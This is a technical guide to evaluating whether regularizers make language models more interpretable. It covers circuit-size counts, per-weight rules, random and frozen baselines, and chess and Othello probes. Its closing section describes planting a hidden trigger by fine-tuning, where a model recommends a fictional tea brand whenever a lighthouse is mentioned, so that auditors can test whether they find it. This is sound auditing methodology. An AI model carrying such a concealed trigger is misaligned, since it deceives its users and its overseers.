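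The test labels should also come from a different source than the training labels. Guide Labs uses a trained annotator to label its data automatically. If such an annotator marked every text about a hospital as "medicine", including texts about parking charges, the model would learn the same mistake. Scoring the model with labels from that annotator would count the mistake as correct.

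## Measuring the size of circuits

Researchers can use labelled concepts to test whether a model keeps two properties apart, but not to learn how it combines them to produce an answer. For that, they look for circuits, which are sets of parts that can perform a task without the rest of the model. If a circuit is small, a person has less to read. However, its size depends heavily on how the evaluator searches for it, and a small circuit can perform the task differently from the full model.

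### How to extract and count a circuit

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task with clear right and wrong answers, and a target loss that the circuit must reach.
2. Choose what to prune. It can be nodes, such as neurons, or edges, which are the connections between nodes.
3. Replace the activation of each pruned node with its mean over ordinary text, so that it no longer responds to the input.
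4. Search for the smallest set of remaining parts that meets the target, and count them.

Each of these choices changes the count. A task that depends only on the previous token will have a small circuit in almost any model, so evaluators should choose the tasks before they see any results.

The target loss matters because the models may not be equally good at the task. On a choice between two answers, a loss of 0.15 nats means a probability of about 86% on the correct answer. If the control's own loss is 0.14, a circuit may need nearly all of the control to reach 0.15. A regularized model with a loss of 0.02 has far more room for pruning, even if its parts are just as entangled. It is best to use tasks that both models do equally well, and to plot circuit size over a range of targets.

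The choice of replacement value can hide part of a circuit. Activation patching, an alternative to using the mean, gives a removed node the value it has on a similar prompt with a different answer. In one task from the weight-sparse study by Gao and colleagues, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name intact, and the nodes that copy it seem unnecessary. Replacing those nodes with their means removes the name, so they have to stay in the circuit.

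The measured reduction in circuit size can depend on whether we count edges or nodes. Suppose two circuits, one from a dense model and one from a weight-sparse model, each contain 20 channels and 20 neurons that read from them. In the dense model, every neuron reads every channel, so the circuit has 400 edges. In the weight-sparse model, each neuron might read only two channels, giving 40 edges. The weight-sparse circuit then has a tenth as many edges but the same number of nodes.

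Finally, a better search finds smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings for each combination of model and task, and the results were poor at first but much better by the end. As with dictionaries, a fair comparison requires tuning both models the same amount.

### The weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code written by GPT-4 models. They let all the weights be nonzero at the start, then gradually lowered the number that could stay nonzero over the first half of training, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. They also added a dense table that predicts the next token from the current one, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store common token pairs.

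They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to tell a list from a dictionary.

They define a node very finely, as one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, they gave every node a number that determines whether it stays, and trained these numbers to reduce both the task loss and the count of remaining nodes. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they substituted the gradient of a smooth curve. They then looked for the smallest number of nodes that met the target loss, usually 0.15. This method found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

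The main score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across the 20 tasks. If one circuit has 10 edges and another has 1,000, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505 and depends almost entirely on the larger circuit.

In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at every target loss. Some of that difference may come from counting edges, as the example with 20 neurons shows. The sparse model's circuits could have far fewer nodes, or similar nodes with fewer connections.

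Their plot of circuit size against pretraining loss showed that widening a model without adding nonzero weights can improve both. The wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more possible positions for them. Training for longer also lowered the pretraining loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

The smallest circuits are easy to read. The one that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the string. These main components have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, so most of their connections lie outside the circuit. The circuit for nested lists has far more outside connections. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the nodes the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers think it would be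 hard to trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save them little work. The researchers had also not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

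### Small circuits that may be unfaithful

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit matches the full model's computation. Gao and colleagues tested it by running the circuit alone, which could do the task, and by removing the circuit from the full model, which then did badly.

A later replication suggests that these tests are too easy to pass. It used weight-sparse models trained on simple English stories, and three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, doing the same in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. The replication mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but only two of them did on the punctuation task, and by a smaller margin.

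Replacing pruned activations with zeros instead of means usually gave much smaller circuits. On the simpler pronoun task, the circuit needed about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with means. The replication therefore used zeros, and then checked what the circuits were doing.

One check used a nonsense task in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only a third as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But on the nonsense task, pruning had evidently created a behaviour that the full model didn't have.

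Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the full model. In one, an attention head that normally attends back to the name instead spread its attention evenly over all the words. This still worked because the remaining nodes in that head responded only to names. In another, a node that signals "male name" in the full model signalled "female name" after pruning.

Some circuits gave different answers from the model on new text. For the task with two names, the search used only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could do well on these by finding the first name's gender, which is the right method, or by finding the second name's gender and choosing the opposite. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the target loss, but many of their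 circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

Part of the problem comes from the normalization step just before the model predicts a token. Suppose the full model's final activation vector has length 10, with 1 unit pointing towards the right answer. After rescaling to length 1, that signal is 0.1. If pruning leaves a vector of length 1 with 0.3 units pointing towards the right answer, the rescaled signal is 0.3, three times as large even though most of its sources are gone. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model prevents this. In the replication, this change made circuits much larger. The circuits generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scale isn't a complete solution.

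Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits wouldn't fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs instead of a constant, and swaps values that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Gao and colleagues argued that mean ablation should rarely make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations usually harm performance. This holds for activations chosen at random, but a search looks for the unusual combinations that help, as the nonsense task shows.

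This undermines the comparison of circuit sizes, since nobody has yet shown that sparse models still have smaller circuits when the search has to find faithful ones. It doesn't prove that the original circuits are unfaithful, because the models and tasks were different and the replication used zeros. It also doesn't count against weight-sparse training itself.

One researcher replied that methods for splitting up a model's weights had a similar problem. When many nodes are available, a search can remove several important ones whose effects cancel out. The suggested remedy is to remove random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit and require the circuit to keep working each time. Evaluators can also test each circuit on a kind of prompt that wasn't used in the search, and compare its nodes' activations before and after pruning. Both the regularized model and the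 control need these checks.

### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, examines whether a short description can specify when a single weight matters across all the kinds of text in the model's training data, rather than on a chosen task.

The researchers set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, let B be the intact model's loss and Z the loss with the weight at zero everywhere. F is the loss when the weight works only where the rule holds, and N is the loss when it works only where the rule doesn't hold. Then:

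recovery = (Z − F) / (Z − B)

inverse = (Z − N) / (Z − B)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.00040 nats. Restoring it only where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.00004, so recovery is 0.90. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves a rise of 0.00034, so the inverse is 0.15 and the score is 0.85. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. Without that limit, a rule that is nearly always true would recover nearly everything. A random rule that holds at a fraction p of positions scores about p, so the limit keeps its score to about 0.5 or less.

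The study tested Gao and colleagues' Python model, the sparse and dense story models from the replication, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample of text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
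| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the best one to quote, because weights can pass by chance when only a single sample is used. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. A conference abstract for the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the single-sample column.

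The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training data. Their percentages have very different denominators because about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. Out of every million weights, the sparse model would have about 20,000 that are nonzero and 1,920 that pass, while the dense model would have 15,000 that pass. The sparse model's advantage is that only about 18,000 of its nonzero weights would remain unexplained, compared with 985,000 in the dense model. The study reports no comparison at equal prediction loss, so some of this difference could be due to capability.

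The size of each weight's effect probably matters too. A dense model spreads its computation over so many weights that removing one hardly changes the loss, which makes any rule hard to verify. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of those in the sparse models passed reliably, but the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

This work answers part of the objection to pruned circuits. Removing a single weight leaves the rest of the model intact, so there aren't many removals whose effects could cancel out, and the surrounding nodes have little chance to take on new roles. Testing each rule on new text also reduces the risk of fitting a narrow task. But the method doesn't test any circuit, so it doesn't show whether the small circuits that Gao and colleagues found are faithful. It identifies when a weight matters but not what it computes, and it may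 miss a weight that matters if another part of the model can compensate for its removal.

The results also depend on what the rules can express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

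### Sparse attention added after pretraining

Training a weight-sparse model from scratch is expensive. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from finished models and made only their attention sparse. An attention head normally lets each token take some information from every earlier token. They added a gate to each of these connections, which is either open or closed, and trained the model to

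minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

The target τ is slightly above the original model's loss. Training automatically puts more weight on prediction when the loss rises above τ and closes more gates when it falls below. This keeps the trained model's loss close to the original's. For GPT-2, the original loss was 3.48 and the target was 3.50. For OLMo-7B, they were 2.25 and 2.29. Both models ended within 0.01 of the target, with only 0.22% of attention connections open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. Training on a single graphics processor took one week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo-7B.

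To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They then counted how many of the highest-ranked heads they had to keep to preserve 90% of that preference. They did the same for individual connections. Across two tasks for each model, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. On a prompt that required GPT-2 to copy a letter, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9.

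These reductions are large, but the number of open connections fell even more, by about 230 times in OLMo and 450 times in GPT-2. Suppose a dense model has 100,000 connections and a task needs 10,000 of them, or 10%. After training, 440 are open and the task needs 103 of them, or 23%. The task needs 97 times fewer connections, so there is much less to read, but it uses a larger share of those that are open. If a regularizer is meant to separate tasks from one another, this share is worth reporting too.

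The count also depends on choices in the procedure. For each model, Draye and colleagues tried replacing removed activations with zeros and with means, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. The circuits for two models may therefore use different replacements, and the replication of the weight-sparse work shows how much that choice can matter. The control was the original model, which didn't receive the extra training. A dense model trained for the same number of additional steps would show how much of the change came from the gates.

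A sparse circuit also does not necessarily explain the model it came from. Only about 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after training. Draye and colleagues regard this reorganization as the purpose of the method, which is reasonable if people are going to use the sparse model. But the new circuit is at best a partial guide to the original model.

### Self-ablating transformers

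In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories so that it would also work with few active units. Each training step computes two predictions, one with the whole model and one with only the k most relevant units active in each layer. The loss is the sum of the two prediction losses. After training, they removed the selection mechanism, which left an ordinary transformer.

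Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) finds a circuit by removing each edge whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. It was used to find the circuit that identifies the right person in sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to". The circuit had 79 edges in the baseline and 30 in the best self-ablating model, which used k = 4.

Ferrao and colleagues were surprised that the models had become less sparse overall, since their L1 norm had risen from 0.44 to 0.76. They conclude that specialization can matter more than sparsity. The circuit results fit that idea, but the rise in L1 norm is weak evidence for it, because the norm depends on the size of the values as well as how many are zero. For example, the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) is sparser than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) but has a higher L1 norm, 4 compared with 2. They also describe the norm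 as a measure of activations in one place and of weights in another. Counting the values that are close to zero, relative to their typical size, would show whether sparsity really fell.

The circuit comparison has two problems of its own. First, the simpler circuit belongs to a weaker model. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.73 to 6.58, which adds about 0.14 nats of loss. Second, the search used the same threshold for every model, which doesn't ensure that the circuits perform equally well. If a model does the task less decisively, each edge has a smaller effect on its output, so more edges fall below the threshold.

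The gain doesn't vary with k in any clear way either. When active units were selected separately in each layer, the circuits had 36, 30, 54 and 36 edges for k = 8, 4, 2 and 1. All four are smaller than the baseline's circuit, but the differences between them may be mostly chance, and testing that would require several seeds per setting.

### Why counts in different units are not comparable

The word "edge" means a single weight in the weight-sparse study and a connection between two tokens in the study of sparse attention. Even when the word has the same meaning, 20 edges can be a very different amount of information in two models, because it takes more information to pick them out of a larger set. The number of bits needed to name k edges out of N is

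log₂ (N choose k)

where "N choose k" is the number of different sets of k edges. For 20 edges out of a million, this is about 338 bits. For 20 out of ten thousand, it is about 205. With 338 bits, one could name about 35 edges in the smaller set, so a circuit of 35 edges there is no more complex, by this measure, than a circuit of 20 in the larger one.

A weight-sparse model can fit both descriptions. Suppose it has a million possible weights, of which ten thousand are nonzero. Identifying the circuit takes 205 bits for someone who already knows which weights are nonzero, and 338 bits for someone who doesn't. Gao and colleagues note that, with the number of nonzero weights fixed, a larger model as a whole also takes more bits to describe, because those weights could be in more places.

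A circuit contains fewer units when the units are larger. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so specifying which 20 are in a circuit takes only about 80 bits. But each head contains 196,608 weights, and those 80 bits don't describe what the weights do. An evaluator should use the same kind of unit for both models and report how many units each model has as well as how many its circuit keeps.

### Complexity inside a node

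Even when two circuits use the same kind of node, their sizes may not be comparable, because each node counts once in pruning whether it represents one feature or several. For example, if a regularizer merges "French" and "legal text" into one channel, a circuit that used two channels now uses one, but the task is no easier to understand.

A node can also carry information in how strongly it is active. In the circuit for nested lists, one channel has different activation levels for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Gao and colleagues tested how common this is by restricting every node in a circuit to two values, then measuring the task loss. If the loss stays low, a person needs to know only whether each node is on or off.

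Models could still perform many tasks when each node was limited to two values, but the results were noisy and didn't track circuit size. Models with more nonzero weights generally handled this limit better, although their circuits were larger. Sparser models may therefore have smaller circuits partly because each node carries more information. Reporting both circuit size and performance with two-valued nodes would show whether a regularizer has shrunk circuits in this way.

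In another example, from the study of individual weights, one neuron in the sparse story model seems from its activations to detect verbs of speech. Its 20 most influential input weights have five kinds of role, including responding to "said" and "whispered", suppressing the neuron on "thought" and "believed", and reacting to punctuation. A circuit diagram would show all this as one node. When a circuit looks unusually small, it is worth sampling some nodes and checking what they respond to outside the task.

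### Counting the error in circuits built on latents

In most models, neurons are too entangled to serve as nodes, so researchers often use a dictionary's latents. To keep the model working, they usually add an error term, the true activation minus the dictionary's reconstruction. This term is a whole unexplained vector, and if it stays in place during pruning, it can account for much of the circuit's performance without being counted in the circuit's size.

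Suppose an evaluator prunes latents until each model keeps 90% of its preference for the right answer, then removes the error terms as well:

| | Control | Regularized |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the circuit | 60 | 20 |
| Preference kept, with error terms | 90% | 90% |
| Preference kept, without error terms | 75% | 35% |

The regularized model's circuit looks three times smaller, but its latents explain much less of the behaviour. For a fair comparison, both circuits would have to reach the same target without the error terms. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report how far each falls short. Errors at several layers can also build on one another, as compound loss shows, so the evaluator needs to remove all the error terms in the same run.

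Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries that predict the outputs of a model's neuron layers from their inputs, on the sparse and original versions of GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the sparse model's graph had 459 latents, which pruning reduced to 82. The graph's replacement score, which measures roughly how much of the influence on the answer passes through latents rather than error terms, was 0.82. The count of 82 therefore leaves out parts that carried nearly a fifth of the influence.

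## Checking a gain against random baselines and known answers

A score is hard to judge without knowing what the same procedure gives when there is no learned structure to find. Evaluators can measure this baseline by training a dictionary on a model with random weights, or by giving the dictionary random parts. They can also test the dictionary on models whose internal information they partly know in advance, or check whether it helps with a practical task.

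### Dictionaries trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. They randomized the models in three ways:

- They replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
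- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input and output.
- They used the weights that the model had before any training, known as step 0.

As a control, they also kept a trained model's weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, so the input didn't identify the token.

They scored 100 latents per dictionary with the fuzzing test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage in interpretability.

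The contrast with the control suggests that high scores depend heavily on each word having a consistent vector, which a random model provides. Suppose the input is x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where each f is a word's or concept's direction and only a few of the values a are nonzero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the same few values are active, so a dictionary can still find them. A transformer also has nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network can even make its inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely. They leave open which effect matters more in the randomized Pythia models.

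The latents from random models were mostly simple. One fired on "papers", and another fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate each latent most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Average entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomized models.

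High entropy alone is no sign of quality, because a latent that fires equally often on eight unrelated words also has 3 bits of entropy. The control's latents had high entropy but poor interpretability scores. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and good scores, meaning they fired on many different words for a reason the judge could follow. If a regularizer raises the average interpretability score without increasing the share of such latents, it has probably produced more single-word detectors.

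Interpretability scores were also similar for a dictionary that reconstructed the activations much less well. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B with a dictionary that had twice as many latents as the model has dimensions, instead of 64 times as many, and 4 active latents instead of 32.

### Which scores separate trained from random

Some metrics distinguish a trained model from a random one much better. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 16,000 latents on the tenth layer of both the finished Pythia-1B and its untrained step-0 version. The finished model scored far higher on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR), and slightly higher on automated interpretability. As mentioned earlier, it scored lower on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), but that comparison is unreliable.

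The probing result fits the idea that random models keep information about words but don't develop more abstract features. A probe on the full activation vector was 94% accurate in the finished model and 84% accurate in the random one, but the random model's latents did about as well as single coordinates of its activation vector, or worse. Much of the information about these concepts was still present in the random model, but the dictionary didn't concentrate it in a few latents.

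The two studies aren't directly comparable. SAEBench used a detection test rather than fuzzing, and its only random model was the step-0 version. Heap and colleagues found that models with matched noise resembled trained models more than step-0 models did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. A trained model may therefore beat a step-0 model partly because its weights are a different size. An evaluator needs a random model whose weights match the trained model's in size.

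### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

A random model shows how much of a score depends on the model's training. To find out how much depends on the dictionary's training, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the dictionary in one of three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps its columns at their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move its columns, but each one must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
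- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, so training can change only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.

The study's summary reports small differences between full training and these baselines: 0.90 against 0.87 for automated interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 for probing with one latent, and 0.72 against 0.73 for editing facts with RAVEL. But these figures don't all come from the same baseline. The probing score is from the frozen decoder and the editing score is from the soft-frozen one. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

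| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches full training on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is much worse at editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. On single-latent probing, the frozen encoder scores about the same as single coordinates of the activation vector, which reached 0.65 in SAEBench. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

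Korznikov and colleagues tested whether full training was better than each baseline, across two kinds of dictionary and three combinations of model and layer. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each dictionary had only three seeds, so the nonsignificant comparisons don't show that the baselines were equally good.

Some of the editing comparisons are also uninformative because no dictionary did well. In a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other answer intact (an isolation score of 1) but never change the targeted one (a cause score of 0).

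The baselines are very strong. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test. The fully trained dictionary improves on that by 0.221 and the frozen decoder by 0.192, or 87% as much. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require the dictionary to learn any decoder directions.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

One objection is that a soft-frozen decoder isn't really random. If r is a column's starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the column can become

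d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This has length 1 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can set u freely, so the learned part can have a length of up to 0.6, which is 36% of the column's length when both are squared.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance that a given feature lies within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any of the columns' 73,728 starting directions. But a column can still move towards the feature and reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a substantial match.

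The study includes results that help to settle how much this matters. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, and a decoder that couldn't move at all. The learned part can be no larger than √(1 − c²), where c is the minimum cosine similarity:

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
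| Fully frozen | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The fully frozen decoder here reconstructs less well than the one in the previous table because its starting directions were uniformly random, like those of the soft-frozen decoders. The decoder in the previous table used random directions drawn to match the spread of the real activations.

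The objection is largely right for editing. Allowing a learned part of 0.31 raises the score from 0.562 to 0.681, 75% of the way to the score with full training, and closes 62% of the gap in explained variance. The soft-frozen decoder's success therefore shows that a modest amount of learning provides most of the gain from full training, not that random directions are good enough.

The objection doesn't explain the probing scores, because the dictionary with a fully frozen decoder did as well as the soft-frozen ones. Its encoder could still learn, though, and probing uses the encoder's output. The frozen baselines test particular parts of a dictionary, so only freezing both the encoder and the decoder would show what happens without learning.

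### Comparing margins

These baselines suggest a way to test a regularizer. Instead of comparing the regularized model's score directly with the control's, the evaluator compares how far each model exceeds its own random twin:

1. Copy each trained model and shuffle the weights within each matrix. Treat the embeddings the same way in both copies.
2. Train fresh dictionaries on all four models, with the same width, range of L0, number of training tokens and tuning effort.
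3. Score all four with the same test and the same text.
4. Subtract each twin's score from its trained model's score. The difference is the margin.

Shuffling a model's weights keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. A shuffled copy is therefore a better baseline than Gaussian noise when a regularizer changes the distribution of the weights. If 99.9% of a model's weights are zero, the same is true of the shuffled copy, whereas Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance has almost no zeros.

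Suppose an evaluator gets these automated interpretability scores:

| | Control | Regularized | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.78 | 0.83 | +0.05 |
| Shuffled twin | 0.74 | 0.82 | +0.08 |
| Margin | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

The raw score rose by 0.05, but the shuffled twin's score rose by 0.08, so the regularized model now scores barely better than a random arrangement of its own weights. The regularizer may have produced weight values that make activations sparse and latents respond to single words, regardless of what the model has learned. If so, the raw gain is not evidence that the learned features have become clearer.

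The margin can shrink even if the regularizer worked. Scores can't exceed 1, so the margin may shrink because both scores are already near 1. The trained model and its twin may also get similar scores from very different latents, as happened in Heap and colleagues' experiments. The evaluator should repeat the comparison with a test that separates trained from random models more clearly, such as sparse probing, and compare the entropy of the two models' latents.

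A growing margin can also be misleading. If both trained models score 0.78 while the shuffled twin's score falls from 0.74 to 0.70, the margin doubles even though the regularized model scores no better. A convincing result needs a higher raw score and a margin at least as large as before.

Margins are also noisier than raw scores. Comparing two margins involves four scores, so if each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the comparison has a standard deviation of 2σ instead of √2σ. For automated interpretability, Chanin's audit measured a σ of about 0.004, which raises the smallest reliable difference from 0.016 to about 0.022. The fall of 0.03 in the example exceeds this threshold, but the threshold accounts only for scoring noise. If the scores of trained models and their twins vary independently and by similar amounts from seed to seed, detecting a given change in the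 margin takes about twice as many trained models as detecting the same change in the raw score. Averaging over several shuffles of each model would reduce the variation that comes from the twins.

Shuffling a very sparse model could cut so many paths that the twin's activations hardly vary with the input, which would make the twin too weak a baseline. Comparing the spread of activations in each twin with that in its trained model would show whether this had happened.

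Some metrics have no meaningful score on a shuffled model. Spliced loss is uninformative because the model predicts poorly with or without a dictionary. RAVEL requires a model that can answer questions, and the first-letter absorption test requires one that can represent spelling. For RAVEL and spliced loss, the evaluator can instead use frozen dictionaries on the intact models and compare how far a fully trained dictionary beats the strongest frozen one on each model.

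Frozen dictionaries also help detect whether a regularizer has squeezed activations into fewer dimensions. If it has, random directions cover the activations better and the frozen baselines improve. A gain that appears equally in fully trained and frozen dictionaries probably comes from this simpler geometry. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the full dictionary, using several seeds where possible, and judging each metric's gap separately. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training three baselines for each of many models would require a lot of compute.

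### Board games with known positions

Random baselines can show that a score is too easy to get, but not whether the latents match what the model represents. Board games allow a more direct test. A model trained only on lists of moves has to track the pieces to predict legal moves, and the evaluator can work out the true position from the same lists.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two such eight-layer models. One learned from 16 million human chess games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The other learned from 20 million random games of Othello. For chess, the paper defines 768 properties of the board, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

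The first of two scores, coverage, is the F1 score of the single latent that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. The second, board reconstruction, can use several latents per property. For each property, it uses 1,000 games to find every latent that is right at least 95% of the time when it fires. In 1,000 other games, it predicts that the property is present whenever any of those latents fires, and then compares the predicted board with the real one.

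Suppose a knight is on f3 in 1,000 positions, and five latents each fire on a separate 180 of them and nowhere else. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.18, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.18/1.18, or 0.31. Together, they detect 900 of the 1,000 positions, for an F1 score of 0.95. This dictionary would score low on coverage but high on reconstruction.

The best real dictionaries showed a similar pattern:

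| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary on random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Here the random models almost completely fail at reconstruction. Unlike the identity of a word, a board position isn't directly available in the input, so the model has to learn to compute it. A good result is therefore much harder to get by accident than a good automated interpretability score. The test can also reveal differences that other metrics miss. For example, doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents barely changed the usual measures of sparsity and fidelity but improved the board scores.

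An evaluator could test a regularizer by training several chess models with and without it. The linear probes measure how much board information each model has, and the dictionaries measure how much of it ends up in readable latents. If reconstruction rose from 0.85 to 0.92 while the probes' score stayed at 0.98 and the models predicted moves equally well, that would be good evidence that the dictionaries recovered these properties better. If the probes' score fell, the model might have lost some board information.

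The labels have to match how the model represents the board. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually track "my king" or "your king" rather than the white or black king, so they tested only positions where white was about to move. If an evaluator used white/black labels on positions from both players' turns, a perfect "my king" latent would look unreliable. A regularizer could change how a model represents the board, so it is worth trying both sets of labels on both models.

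The test covers only properties that researchers thought to list. Success at chess also may not carry over to language. Heap and colleagues point out that useful concepts in a game need not be rare, whereas many concepts in language are. A regularizer that relies on rare features might therefore work better on language models than on chess models.

### Planted behaviour

An evaluator can create a known answer in a language model, which has no board to check against, by planting a behaviour in it. For example, the evaluator could fine-tune the model to recommend a fictional brand of tea whenever a user mentions a lighthouse. Investigators who don't know the rule then use a dictionary to search for it, and the evaluator records whether they find it and how many latents they inspect.

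A fair comparison requires planting the same rules in the regularized model and its control, and checking that each rule works equally often in both. If the claim is about models trained with the regularizer throughout, the regularizer should stay active during this fine-tuning, because the planted behaviour may otherwise use internal directions that it never shaped. New dictionaries also need to train on text that sometimes triggers the behaviour, because a dictionary trained without such text is unlikely to learn a latent for it.

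The experiment should also include some models with no planted rule, to measure how often investigators report one that doesn't exist. Some investigators should work without a dictionary, using only conversations with the model. If they find the rule as quickly as investigators who have the dictionary, the dictionary hasn't helped.

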